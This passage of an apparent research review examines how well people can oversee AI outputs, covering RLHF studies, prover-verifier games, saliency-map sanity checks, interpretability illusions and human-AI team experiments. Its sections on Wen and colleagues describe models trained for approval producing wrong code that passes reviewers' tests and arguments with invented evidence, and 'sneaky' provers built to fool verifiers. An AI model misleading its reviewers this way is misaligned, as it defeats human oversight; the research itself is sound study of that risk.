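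P(y|s) = Σ P(y|x) · P(x|s), summed over every x.

If Y can be produced from X, an ideal reader does at least as well on average with X as with Y, whatever the decision, because they could produce Y from X and then decide exactly as they would have with Y. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if X is at least as good as Y for every decision, then Y can be produced from X. Many pairs of displays have no such ranking. One summary of a log might list the errors and another the costs, and which is more useful depends on the question.

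A summary written only from an action log therefore cannot serve an ideal reader better than the log does. An ideal reader has unlimited time, overlooks nothing and draws every correct inference. Summaries can help real readers only because real readers fall short of this ideal, most obviously in time and attention. The theorem does not apply to a display that adds new information. The white lines in the robot-hand scene did this, and a tool that reran an agent's tests would too.

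Suppose a log has 400 lines, one of which records a fatal error. A reader with time for 40 lines, chosen at random, finds the error 10% of the time. If a short summary includes that line 70% of the time, someone who reads the whole summary finds the error 70% of the time. To do as well with the log, they would have to read 280 randomly chosen lines. In the other 30% of cases, the summary omits the line, so even a careful reader of the summary will miss the error.

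The reason the summary drops the line also matters. If a summariser drops lines at random, a second, independent summary of the same log raises the chance of finding the error to 91%. If it always drops a certain kind of line, such as a fatal error worded like a routine notice, more summaries don't help. Sampling is slow, but it can find any kind of line. When the same fault occurs in 20 logs, a reader who samples 40 lines from each has an 88% chance of finding it at least once, while a reader of summaries that always omit it has no chance.

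The reviewer's belief matters here as much as it did with the empty log. If one log in ten contains a fatal error, a log with a clean summary still has about a 3% chance of containing one. A reviewer who assumes summaries are complete will put that chance at zero. Training a system on that reviewer's judgements would reward it for failing in ways the summariser leaves out.

### Language models trained for the approval of hurried reviewers

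Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human feedback makes real people worse at judging its outputs. For each of two tasks with known right answers, they hired people to judge outputs from before and after the training. These reviewers had a time limit and weren't told which version had produced each output.

In one task, a small language model wrote Python programs for difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. In a pilot study, people checking such programs had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests each, so during training the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. The reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).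 Ten students with Python experience then judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it and write their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

In the other task, a model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. The researchers trained this model twice, once with a task-specific reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and once with a general one that imitated the preferences of visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots.

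| | Programs | Answers, task-specific reward | Answers, general reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of outputs approved | 14.3 points | 6.0 points | 9.4 points |
| Reviewers' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% → 45.7% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted | 29.6% → 47.9% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Reviewers approved more outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. With the task-specific reward, reviewers did worse than chance. The last row is the miss rate, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate.

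The approval and error rates in the first two rows indicate which kind of mistake became more common. If the number of correct outputs stays the same, accepting one more wrong output raises both rates equally, while rejecting one more correct output raises the error rate and lowers the approval rate. For programs, both rates rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the new mistakes were wrong programs that reviewers accepted. If the students had only become more reluctant to flag programs, false alarms would have fallen too, but they hardly changed. The students' sensitivity must therefore have fallen.

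The students tried at least as hard on programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. The error rate rose for nine of the ten students, but with so few people the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The question-answering results had stronger statistical support (p = 0.003 for both rewards).

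Training changed the model's wrong programs in ways that made reviewers' usual checks less likely to catch them. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but afterwards it could pass all three to five. The wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which led reviewers to rely on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewers tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. In the question-answering task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments.

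This closely matches the model of Lang and colleagues. A few easy tests show reviewers only part of how a program behaves, and training improved the part they could see. After training, approval was higher and reviewers overestimated the model more, which is deceptive inflation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

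### How typical was the training?

After examining the code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute Wen and colleagues' presentation of their training as standard practice. The training code cut the passage given to the question-answering model to fewer than 500 tokens. The critics had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. The question-answering model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training had little to improve except persuasiveness. When the critics repeated the original training, the models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

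They then repaired the version with the general reward by giving both models the full passage, switching to a newer language model that could read that much text, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the original result also seems to have depended on the model or prompt.

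Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out by design, to represent human judges who lack the time to read everything. That situation is reasonable to study, but the paper did not mention it, and a developer who wanted correct answers would normally supply the text. The question-answering results are therefore good evidence about training with a judge who cannot see what matters, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect. The critics do accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

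Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would judge the repaired model's answers more accurately. They also did not retrain the programming model that produced the rise from 31.3% to 45.7%. About a third of that model's problem descriptions were cut short too, but since most were complete, the cuts probably explain less of that result. A limit on the length of its programs may have encouraged dense code.

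### Training models to write solutions that people can check

Training a model only to reach correct answers can make its solutions harder for people to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on. According to OpenAI, where the team did this work, these reviewers made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained version of the model.

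This seems to conflict with the finding by Wen and colleagues that models trained for correctness misled people less. Training length may explain the difference, since the mathematical solutions became stranger as training went on. But the tasks and time limits also differed, and no experiment has separated these possible causes.

Kirchner and colleagues then looked for a way to keep solutions *legible*, meaning clear enough for a reader to accept the correct ones and spot the errors in the others. Their method uses a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which stands in for a human checker. Training goes in rounds:

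1. The verifier learns to score solutions from examples whose correctness is known.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role it earns the most for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's examples and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

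The method aims for two properties. *Completeness* means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that perfect versions of both exist exactly when a certain equilibrium of this game exists, but real models only approximate them. As the rounds went on, sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool the verifier.

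The solutions became easier for people to check as well, although no human had taken part in the training. By the end, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the untrained model, and the prover solved substantially more problems than that model did. It still solved fewer than the model trained for correctness alone, a loss of accuracy that the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

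The method worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable with a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Rewarding the prover only for a high score from the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct, did not significantly improve people's accuracy. This result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it fits the results of Wen and colleagues, who also trained models only for approval.

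The evidence is weaker on whether people can catch errors in such solutions. In the same flawed pilot work, people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds, as its mistakes became subtler. A style that makes good solutions easy to follow may also make a well-placed error easier to miss. The main results are percentages of correct verdicts, which do not separate sensitivity from response bias. The method also needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tried it on only one collection of fairly easy problems.

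A legible solution need not be faithful, either. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a solution that people can check from an explanation of how the model reached its answer, and their training aims only at the first. They suggested that one model could solve the problem in whatever way works best and another could rewrite the result for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) follows up this suggestion by leaving the solving model fixed and training a "translator" to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. In their examples, the researchers improved legibility without losing accuracy, but they left tests with human readers to future work. Readers of such a translation could check whether the argument holds, but they would not see the working that produced the answer.

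## Tests of explanation tools and of the people who use them

A person who checks a clearly written solution still does not see how the model reached it. Developers of explanation tools try to show some of the model's inner working, for example by colouring the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier or by labelling the features inside a language model. These displays can mislead reviewers in two ways. A display may hardly depend on the model, in which case it would look just as convincing if the model were broken. Researchers can test for this without human subjects by changing the model and producing the display again. Reviewers may also misread an accurate display or look at the wrong part of it, and researchers have to watch people use the display to find this out.

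### Computing a saliency map

An image classifier takes in a picture as a long list of numbers, which give the brightness of each pixel, and puts out a score for every category it has learned. Write x for the picture and S(x) for the score of one category, such as "junco", a small bird. The simplest saliency map is the gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

which has one value for each number in the picture. The value is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the junco score by 0.03, for example, the pixel's value is 3. A program computes all the values in one backward pass through the network and colours each pixel accordingly.

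For a model with two inputs and the score S = 3x₁ − x₂, the gradient map is (3, −1), which are the model's weights. In a real network, the gradient depends on millions of weights and differs from picture to picture, but it should still change when the weights do.

Plain gradient maps often look noisy, and researchers have invented many variants that look cleaner. Some multiply the gradient by the picture itself. One of these, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over a series of pictures that runs from a baseline x̄, such as a black square, to the real picture x:

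E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

Another variant, Guided Backpropagation, sets negative values to zero at certain points on the way back through the network. It produces crisp drawings in which the object is easy to recognise.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend at all on what a classifier has learned. The question matters because a map that highlights a bird's head and wings looks like good evidence that the classifier has learned to recognise birds.

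In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the picture. They recomputed the maps after each step. By the end, nothing the network had learned was left. They ran the test on a large photograph classifier and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and items of clothing.

| Method | How it computes the map | Effect of randomising the weights |
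|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the score for each pixel | The map changed |
| GradCAM | Gradient at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels | The map changed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | The object stayed visible, but positive and negative values no longer matched the original |
| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient from baseline to picture, times the difference between them | Same as for gradient × input |
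| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient with negative values removed on the way back | The map hardly changed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times Guided Backpropagation | The map hardly changed |

For a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the labels. The networks were no more accurate than chance on new pictures, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for the network's answer. The researchers point out that if a map stays the same after someone has assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, it explains nothing about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

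Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the picture, so an outline can survive even in a map from a random network. The background of a handwritten digit consists of zeros, so gradient × input is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the digit stands out. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a model or training data. Some of the saliency maps looked very similar to its drawings. Anyone with the picture can make the same drawing, so by Blackwell's ordering the drawing gives an ideal reader no information about the model. But it highlights the parts of an object that people expect to matter, so a map's appearance is an unreliable way to judge it.

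The result of the test also depends on the pictures. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), researchers used pictures of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the answer, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, there is little else to highlight, which may partly explain why the same method did so badly in the original test.

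Failing the test is therefore a serious warning about a method on a given kind of picture, but it doesn't prove that the method's maps never depend on the model. Passing establishes even less, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels, and researchers usually have no correct map to compare it with. They still use the test as a minimum requirement. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a new kind of image classifier changed greatly when its weights were randomized.

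### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal was significantly related to the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of tests. A scanner measures thousands of small volumes of brain, and each one has some chance of passing a statistical test by luck. With 10,000 volumes and a 5% threshold, about 500 would pass even if none of their signals were related to the photographs.

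*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the analogy to tools for explaining AI. Here, a dead salmon is a system that is known to lack the mechanism under study but for which an analysis still returns an explanation. The paper collects cases in which researchers obtained plausible explanations from random neural networks. Their methods included saliency maps, searches for the small "circuit" of components responsible for some behaviour, and *probes*, which are simple programs trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity.

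Correcting for the number of tests removes only the easy cases. In a harder one, the researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the internal activity of BERT, a language model from 2018. The probes did much better than chance at every layer. That doesn't show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, because the words themselves contain information that a probe can use. Even in a network that has learned nothing, a review containing "awful" produces different activity from one containing "superb".

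The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and compare it with what the same method finds in random networks. Researchers first measure how well the explanation fits the trained model, for example by the accuracy of a probe. They then randomise the model's weights B times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

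If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test doesn't have to take much compute.

The researchers ran it with 100 random networks on each of three questions. For the film reviews, no layer of BERT was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers were. The third question was whether a small language model represents where places are in the world. A probe could recover about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the numbers that stand for the place names, before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. The model had therefore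 learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

A null test of this kind cannot help when two explanations fit the trained model equally well. In the paper's small example, an input X is either 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that the output is still correct and may conclude that A produces it. Another who switches off A gets the same perfect result and credits B. When X is 0, however, setting either A or B to 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that both components matter. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish between the rival explanations. The experiments can also disturb what they measure, as Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found in *Schrödinger's CoT* when they altered steps in a model's reasoning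 text.

For this reason the proposal goes beyond adding a significance test. Researchers would have to state which questions their explanation should answer and what forms of explanation they considered. They would then score each candidate e by its average error,

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. If several explanations reach the same low score, researchers should report all of them and not pick one. People who expect better tools to solve the problem might object that all this is unnecessary. The paper replies that many of the better tools so far are themselves statistical remedies, such as random baselines, which researchers have introduced one case at a time.

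### Features with misleading examples and labels

Researchers who want to know what a feature inside a language model represents usually begin with its *top-activating examples*, the pieces of text to which it responds most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined these examples for individual neurons in BERT's last layer. The top examples for neuron 221 depended on the collection of text. In questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In sentences from Wikipedia, they were about events on particular dates, such as the Battle of Britain, and in novels they described people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who saw only the Quora examples would naturally conclude that the neuron has something to do with songs.

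The examples in each set were genuine and had a clear pattern, but the pattern differed from set to set. Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated 25 randomly chosen neurons and found that 80% of the sets of ten top examples had a pattern that two annotators both noticed. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. They also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random mixtures of neurons, which have no special role in the model, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore no evidence that the model uses a neuron to represent one concept.

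The illusion arises partly because BERT's internal activity places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each collection also covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so a different collection supplies a different group of similar sentences. Showing a reviewer examples from several collections would expose the illusion, but it would not reveal what the neuron does.

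A large model has too many neurons or features for people to inspect by hand, so researchers have other language models write labels describing what each one responds to. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 labels from the highest-scoring 0.6%. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Overall, the neurons responded to only 64% of the text that their labels described, and the labels described only 50% of the text the neurons responded to.

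These labels had scored well because GPT-4's scoring method rarely tested them on text that would expose their errors. For each neuron, GPT-4 used the label to predict the neuron's activity on ten excerpts, five that had produced strong responses and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". An excerpt containing "2001" would show that the label is wrong. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts will contain it, so the wrong label will almost always get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing sentences that contained whatever the label described.

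Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the neurons in the way their labels suggest. For a neuron labelled "years", the model might be given the sentence "The year after 2023 is" to complete. The experimenter runs the model on a sentence with a different year, records the neuron's value, and inserts that value while the model processes the original sentence. If the neuron carries the year, the model's answer should change to the one that fits the other sentence. They found no evidence that the neurons played this causal role.

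GPT-2 XL is an old model, and researchers have since moved from single neurons to features found with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. These features are often easier to label than neurons, but Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that labels can score well even when a model's weights are random. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 7 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. Another language model labelled 100 features at a time, then used each label to recognise which words activated the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well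 as labels for the trained models.

The labels for the random models could still be accurate, because their features tended to respond to only one or a few words, which makes a feature easy to label. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, but the score did not reflect this difference. A reviewer therefore learns from a high score that the label predicts the feature's activity fairly well, but not whether training produced the feature.

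Scores can also have more basic faults. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested whether common scores fall when a label fits a neuron less well because correct examples are missing or extra ones are included. In two tests on an image classifier, recall, a popular score, never fell when extra examples were added, and precision fell only about half the time when correct ones were removed. Correlation responded properly in at least 99% of cases. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) ran a similar test on tools that explain an image classifier through concepts such as "wheel" or "window". They gradually replaced the concepts with random ones, which should make an explanation less faithful. Earlier measures of faithfulness did not register the decline. By a measure that did, many visually appealing explanations were unfaithful.

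An experiment that appears to confirm a feature's label may still cover too little. Researchers often check a feature by *steering*, or artificially strengthening or weakening it to see how the model's answers change. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature whose top examples earned it the label "AI self-disclaimer", for statements such as "as an AI, I have no feelings". Without steering, 87.5% of a small model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer, and strengthening the feature should have produced more. At a moderate strength, the model instead began to write like a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that strength the disclaimers were gone. Many of the philosophical answers were not fully coherent, so some of the change was due to damage to the model. In a second model, steering a similar feature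 cleanly replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we". The label described the text in which the feature was active, but not the effect of steering it.

Researchers now want people to check the labels again, though people can inspect only a small share of them. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that compares labels from three language models and three scores for each feature. A researcher inspects a sample and decides whether each problem lies in the label or in the feature itself, and a program extends these decisions to the rest. In a case study, three specialists used the display on a set of 16,384 features. However, if all three models are given the same misleading top examples, they may well produce the same misleading label.

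### Apartment prices with visible and hidden workings

All these faults are in the tool. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided them by using a model simple enough to display with complete accuracy. The model predicted New York apartment prices by multiplying figures such as floor area by fixed amounts and adding up the results. The researchers could then test whether seeing this calculation helped people use the model.

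In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated what apartments had sold for. Four groups had help from a model, and a fifth had none. The model used either two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and participants saw either its workings or only its prediction. Each of the four groups had a different combination. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the four model groups saw the same predictions for all apartments but one. After ten practice apartments, participants in the model groups guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

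People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, so the display helped them understand the model. But on ordinary apartments they followed the predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see how the model worked corrected this prediction significantly less than people who could not (p = 0.003). Yet the display had all the information they needed to find the mistake, since the three bathrooms alone added $1,050,000 to the predicted price.

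The other unusual apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the model's prediction for it was badly wrong. People who saw the model's workings did not stay significantly closer to its prediction than those who did not, but their own estimates were somewhat further from the real sale price. People with no model at all did better on this apartment than those who had one, though the model improved estimates for ordinary apartments.

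A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave nearly the same results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. Those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had in the earlier experiments. In a fourth experiment, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment had an unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings nearly disappeared.

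This supports the researchers' explanation that people had overlooked the unusual layout. Hutchins's account of the cockpit suggests why displaying the model's workings would encourage this oversight. The display makes it easy to see how the model arrived at its price, but it doesn't help people judge whether the calculation makes sense for this apartment, which the note addressed directly.

The evidence of harm comes from only two unusual apartments, one of which the researchers had invented, and the participants were not estate agents. The experiment measured how far people moved away from a prediction, not whether they flagged it as wrong, so it gives no hit rate or d′. It is still strong evidence that showing a model's workings can do harm, because the model, the apartments and nearly all the predictions were the same for everyone.

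### Data scientists and their own tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, the intended users of interpretability tools. After six pilot interviews about common problems in building models, they observed 11 data scientists using the tools and surveyed a larger group.

The study covered two tools. One was a *generalised additive model*, which predicts by adding up one curve for each input, such as age or income. Plotting the curves shows users the model itself. The other, SHAP, explains a separate model's predictions by dividing each one among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff fairly among players.

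The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, and few of them could accurately describe what the visualisations showed. The additive model's curves are exact, so a randomisation test could find no fault with them, and anyone who misunderstood the model had misread an accurate display. SHAP's shares simplify what the other model does, so it is harder to tell whether a misunderstanding came from the display or from misreading it.

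Because the study observed so few people, it is better evidence of the kinds of misunderstanding that occur than of how common they are. It does show that developers cannot assume specialists will notice when a tool's output makes no sense. Training in how to read a plot may help, but it would not have given the apartment buyers a reason to look at the number of bedrooms.

### Explanations that raise agreement

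Reviewers can understand an explanation correctly and still misuse it by treating its presence as a reason to agree. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with three sets of decision tasks. They chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that people and AI had a real chance to correct each other's mistakes. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, and others also saw an explanation.

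People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not add to this improvement, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, the explanations shifted response bias towards accepting without clearly increasing sensitivity. Irons and colleagues later found much the same with explanations written by a language model.

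Bansal and colleagues also noticed that earlier studies had found a benefit from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best team. In that situation, an explanation could seem useful without helping anyone recognise errors. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and people accept 90% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. If an explanation then makes them more willing to accept any recommendation, they might accept 94% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones, with the same d′.

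| | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, AI right 95% of the time | 88% | 91% |
| All cases, AI right 70% of the time | 78% | 78% |
| Only cases where the AI is right | 90% | 94% |
| Only cases where the AI is wrong | 50% | 39% |

With the highly accurate AI, the explanation appears to improve people's decisions by three points, but they would have reached 95% by accepting every recommendation. With the weaker AI, the same explanation has almost no effect on overall accuracy. In both cases, people catch fewer of the AI's errors. An experimenter can see this only by reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations.

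### People and AI compared with the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scales, they used a standardised difference called Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average of people with AI − average of the better one alone) / standard deviation.

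Across 370 comparisons, combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If results follow a bell curve, the average combination performed at about the 41st percentile of whichever was better alone. The better of the two is a demanding standard, because an organisation does not always know beforehand whether its people or its AI will do better. The combinations did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64).

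The average combines two different results. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than people alone, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to take advice. People who are worse than the AI reject too many of its correct answers, much as participants in the apartment experiment made their estimates less accurate by departing from the model.

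Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to make a decision, such as choosing between given answers. They did significantly better when the task was to create something, such as a text, than when it was to make a decision. Review is a decision task, so the result for decisions is more relevant here. But in many of these experiments people received advice on a question they could also answer themselves, which is different from checking a long document or an agent's actions.

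Most of the AI systems in those experiments were older programs that classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). More capable AI had not removed this shortfall, though the second figure comes from only 171 comparisons because most researchers had not tested the AI by itself.

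People gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This would be expected if explanations make people agree more often with an AI that is better than they are, so it does not necessarily contradict Bansal and colleagues. The comparison with people working alone cannot distinguish more frequent agreement from a real improvement in spotting the AI's errors. Studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways, such as the tasks they used.

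Dividing the work looked more promising. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, compared both with people alone (p = 0.005) and with whichever of the two did better alone (p = 0.031). These findings are exploratory, the studies varied widely, and the automated pipeline may have introduced errors. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage and had an AI agent from a different model family check a larger sample.

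## Experiments with reasoning texts and written explanations

People need some training to read a saliency map, but anyone who knows the language can follow a language model's written explanation. Some of these explanations are reasoning texts, and others are justifications the model writes after its answer. A reviewer might use either kind to find out how the model reached its answer, for example whether it relied on a fact it should have ignored, or only to check whether the answer is right. Researchers have tested these two uses separately. As with legible solutions, an explanation can help a reviewer check the answer even if it doesn't show how the model reached it.

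### Deleting one sentence at a time

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences of a reasoning text influenced later ones. They used texts that two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, had written while solving 15 easy arithmetic problems. To measure influence, they deleted one sentence, left all the others in place, and had the model write a later sentence, the *target*, again. If q is the problem, s₁, s₂ and so on are the sentences, and M is the sentence the model writes next, then the target sₜ depends on an earlier sentence s_c when

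M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c) ≠ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁),

where ≠ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The model always chose the most likely next word, so any difference had to come from the deletion. A second language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were. Levy and colleagues counted only clear cases, and when they checked 200 sentences by hand they agreed with every rating.

They then gave 50 multiple-choice questions to 80 native English speakers with university degrees. In one of them, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the weekly total. The target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. Participants saw the text up to that point, with four sentences marked:

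- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step"
- D: an announcement that the first thing to do is understand the components

Only one of the four changes the target when deleted. As a hint, participants also saw how the new target would begin, in this case with a remark about what to find first. The correct answer is C. B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the figure of 60 metres, but that figure also appears in the problem, so the model could state it without B.

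Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With 4,000 answers the difference is probably real, but it is small, and nobody scored above 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, nor did people familiar with reasoning texts. On 25 of the questions at least half the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Scores were higher for DeepSeek-R1's texts (37.8%) than for Qwen3's (20.9%). Guessing would have given about 25% on both, so readers of Qwen3's texts seem to have had a definite but often wrong idea of what mattered.

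### Is deletion a fair measure of influence?

Levy and colleagues conclude that the story people find in a reasoning text differs from the process that produced it. That conclusion depends on how well deleting single sentences measures their influence, and the method has several weaknesses.

Deleting one sentence at a time misses information that appears twice. The model may well have used sentence B when it wrote about the 60 metres, but with B gone it could take the number from the problem. Similarly, in the example of two components that each copy an input, switching off either one left the output unchanged. Deleting sentences in groups would catch some of these cases.

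The method also treats influence as all or nothing. Suppose the model is about to begin a sentence with either "Wait" or "Therefore", and "Wait" has a 51% chance. A deletion that lowers the chance to 49% changes the word, and perhaps the whole sentence, so it counts as full influence. If the chance had started at 99%, a deletion that lowered it to 60% wouldn't change the word, so it would count as no influence. The experimenters could have avoided this by comparing probabilities or by generating many continuations with some randomness.

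One item may be an example of this problem. The model has worked out that 16 discounted glasses cost $64, and the target sentence is "Wait, is that right?" Participants most often chose the sentence that calculates the discounted price, but the correct answer was the opening remark, "Okay, let's see." With that remark deleted, the model went straight on to state the total. A hesitant opening may make a model more likely to double-check its work many sentences later, or the two continuations may have been so close to equally likely that a trivial edit could change which one the model produced.

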